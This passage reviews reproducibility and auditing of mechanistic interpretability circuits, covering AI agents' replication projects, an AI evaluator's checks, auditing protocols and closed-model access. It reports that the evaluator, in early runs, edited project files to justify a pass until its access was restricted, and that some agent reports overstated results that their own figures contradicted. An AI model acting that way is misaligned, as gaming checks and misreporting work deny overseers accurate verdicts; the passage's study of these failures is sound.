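Agent-made projects also had to pursue the goal they were given. More than 90 per cent of all projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 per cent failed at least one coherence check. Common causes of code failures were missing packages, models that didn't load and arrays of the wrong shape. The most common coherence failure was the lack of a measure of uncertainty, found in all 20 agent-made projects and four of the ten human ones.

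The 90 per cent figure is less serious than it sounds, because one redundant block of code is enough to fail a project on reproducibility, even if every result repeats exactly. The evaluator also ran three times, and a failure in any run counted. On average, projects passed 75 to 79 per cent of the individual checks, depending on their kind. The replication tasks also provide little evidence about the original papers, because the evaluator was checking the agent's new experiments, not the published ones.

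The generalisability test, by contrast, is lenient. The evaluator had up to three attempts to find one supporting example and sometimes checked only a broad claim, such as whether early layers played a similar role in another model.

Three of the paper's authors checked the same projects by hand, one person per project, and found 87 failures. The evaluator found 67 of these and 51 others, and agreed with the human verdicts more than 80 per cent of the time. Agreement fell to about 45 per cent on average when an AI evaluator could not run the code or saw only the final report. These results support letting the evaluator run the code, but the human judges had helped design the system, so their verdicts were not an independent standard. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, until Bai and colleagues restricted its access.

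### Missing information or faulty analysis

The individual cases show where a fuller description would have helped.

| Project | What went wrong | Would a fuller description have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acronyms (agent) | The reported score of 0.66 covered only the first 20 examples, while the full set gave 0.72 | Yes, by stating which examples the score covered |
| IOI (agent) | The circuit kept −4.2 per cent of the right name's lead, but the report said this "strongly supports" the hypothesis | No, the analysis was wrong |
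| Unanswerable questions (agent) | Ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation, but the report still called it important | No, the analysis was wrong |
| Uncertainty (agent) | A human judge objected to an unexplained switch to GPT-2 medium, which the code made because another model failed to load | Yes, by giving the reason |
| Multilingual instructions (agent) | A neuron's score came from one translation task instead of the average over the full task | Partly, since naming the prompts behind the score would have exposed the error |
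| Concept erasure (human) | The repository had no code for two published sets of experiments | Yes, by including the code |
| Belief tracking (human) | A notebook had a missing bracket and would not open | No, but an automatic file check would have caught it |

The acronyms case is the best argument for a fuller record, because the human judge found nothing wrong with that project. In the IOI case, the project's output included the figure that contradicted the conclusion. Bai and colleagues suspect the agent may have relied on its memory of the published result. A shared format can't prevent this, but software could flag any circuit that scores below zero or worse than a random one.

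### Published circuits as an answer key

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes a test in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 received the components of six published circuits and had to work out what each component did. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with human researchers, but the comparison had two weaknesses.

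The published labels were not always reliable. In their study of IOI, Tigges and colleagues had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head. On 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. It might still behave that way in IOI sentences. If the label had come with the text used to test it and the share of cases that fitted, readers could have seen how far it applied.

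The other weakness was that Claude could answer partly from memory. Without running any experiments, it could list the IOI circuit's name movers and S-inhibition heads correctly, though it added two wrong heads to the duplicate token class. The experiments did influence its answers, since its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced more than 70 per cent of the signal in the results with noise. Even so, agreement with a well-known paper is weak evidence of replication, both here and in Bai's replication tasks.

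The researchers therefore proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers used these swaps to score how well a grouping puts similar heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18, so the role names reflect real similarities between heads, but the boundaries between the groups are far from sharp.

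### What an auditor would need

Lan and colleagues want auditing protocols for hospitals, financial firms, regulators and others who have to decide whether to rely on an interpretability claim. They also hope to help academic reviewers who are new to the field. The regulations they discuss call for transparency or explanations of decisions but don't prescribe a method, so the demand for audited circuits is still mostly a prediction.

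In their hypothetical medical audit, the auditor receives the model checkpoint, tokenizer, random seeds, hardware details, exact version of the code and evaluation prompts. The audit then has four main stages:

1. Define the behaviour and check that the prompts test it.
2. Confirm that the counterfactual prompts change the model's answer while remaining realistic.
3. Repeat the main results with new seeds and prompts that the study didn't use.
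4. Check that the metric fits the claim, then vary the metric, seeds and prompts to see whether the conclusion survives.

The online platform that Lan and colleagues propose for continuous reviewing has no users yet, but they have built a small tool in which a language model reads a written explanation of a circuit and looks for ten kinds of evidence. On a toy explanation of IOI, it found eight. The two it did not find were a test with several random seeds and a check of what happens when equally scored components are removed in a different order. The tool reads only the text, so it can't check whether the evidence is correct. Bai's results suggest this is a serious limitation.

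The case for a shared platform is stronger, because audits of published circuits can be hard to find. Lan and colleagues describe a researcher who retested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only fractions of the original logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. The result appeared as a comment under a blog post, where someone reusing the circuit could easily miss it.

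Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu's *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audits existing papers by examining what they reported, without rerunning experiments. An identification assumption is something that must be true for an experiment to support a causal claim. For example, a researcher who ablates a head may have to assume that no other head takes over its job. None of the ten papers in the first audit had a section stating such assumptions, and neither did any of the 30 papers that two people checked in a second audit. Some of the more detailed counts depended on how the auditors applied their rules. Lin and Liu recommend that authors list their assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. Circuit descriptions would benefit from including this information, because scores alone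 don't reveal it.

### A community replication harness

In April 2026, Lin and colleagues at Neuronpedia featured MechInterp-Replication, a harness for repeating experiments from interpretability papers on different models. Zach Goldfine built it while taking a course in interpretability. A user asks a coding agent to replicate a paper on a chosen model, then submits the results to a shared repository. The harness can run on a laptop, and the suggested example uses a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

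Its first result was a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, using six open models with one to nine billion parameters. This tests whether the findings extend to other models, but it does not replicate a circuit.

Neuronpedia particularly liked the prospect of standard result tables. Its wish list also included generating code and notebooks as well as data and text, so that others could quickly rerun a replication, and comparing the harness with replications done by hand. Without these, a reader would struggle to tell whether a failed replication came from a problem with the original paper, the new model or the coding agent.

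### Circuits in closed models

Outsiders can't reproduce some published circuits because they lack access to the model's internals. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) presents attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Readers can explore the graphs and judge whether the labels fit the example texts. But Anthropic has not released the model's weights or the dictionary behind the graphs, and ordinary access to Claude doesn't show which features produced an answer. As a result, nobody outside the company can regenerate a graph, make one for another prompt or repeat the steering experiments.

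The obstacle is access to the model, which more fields in the graph file would not provide. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) includes a conference checklist under which authors may limit access to closed models, but other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results".

Outside researchers can apply the method to an open model, as Goodfire did with GPT-2 small. That tests the method but can't confirm a particular circuit in Claude. Anthropic could allow a more direct check by running outside researchers' experiments on its own servers, much as NDIF does with open models, or by giving an auditor confidential access. The auditor would need the feature dictionary as well as the model.
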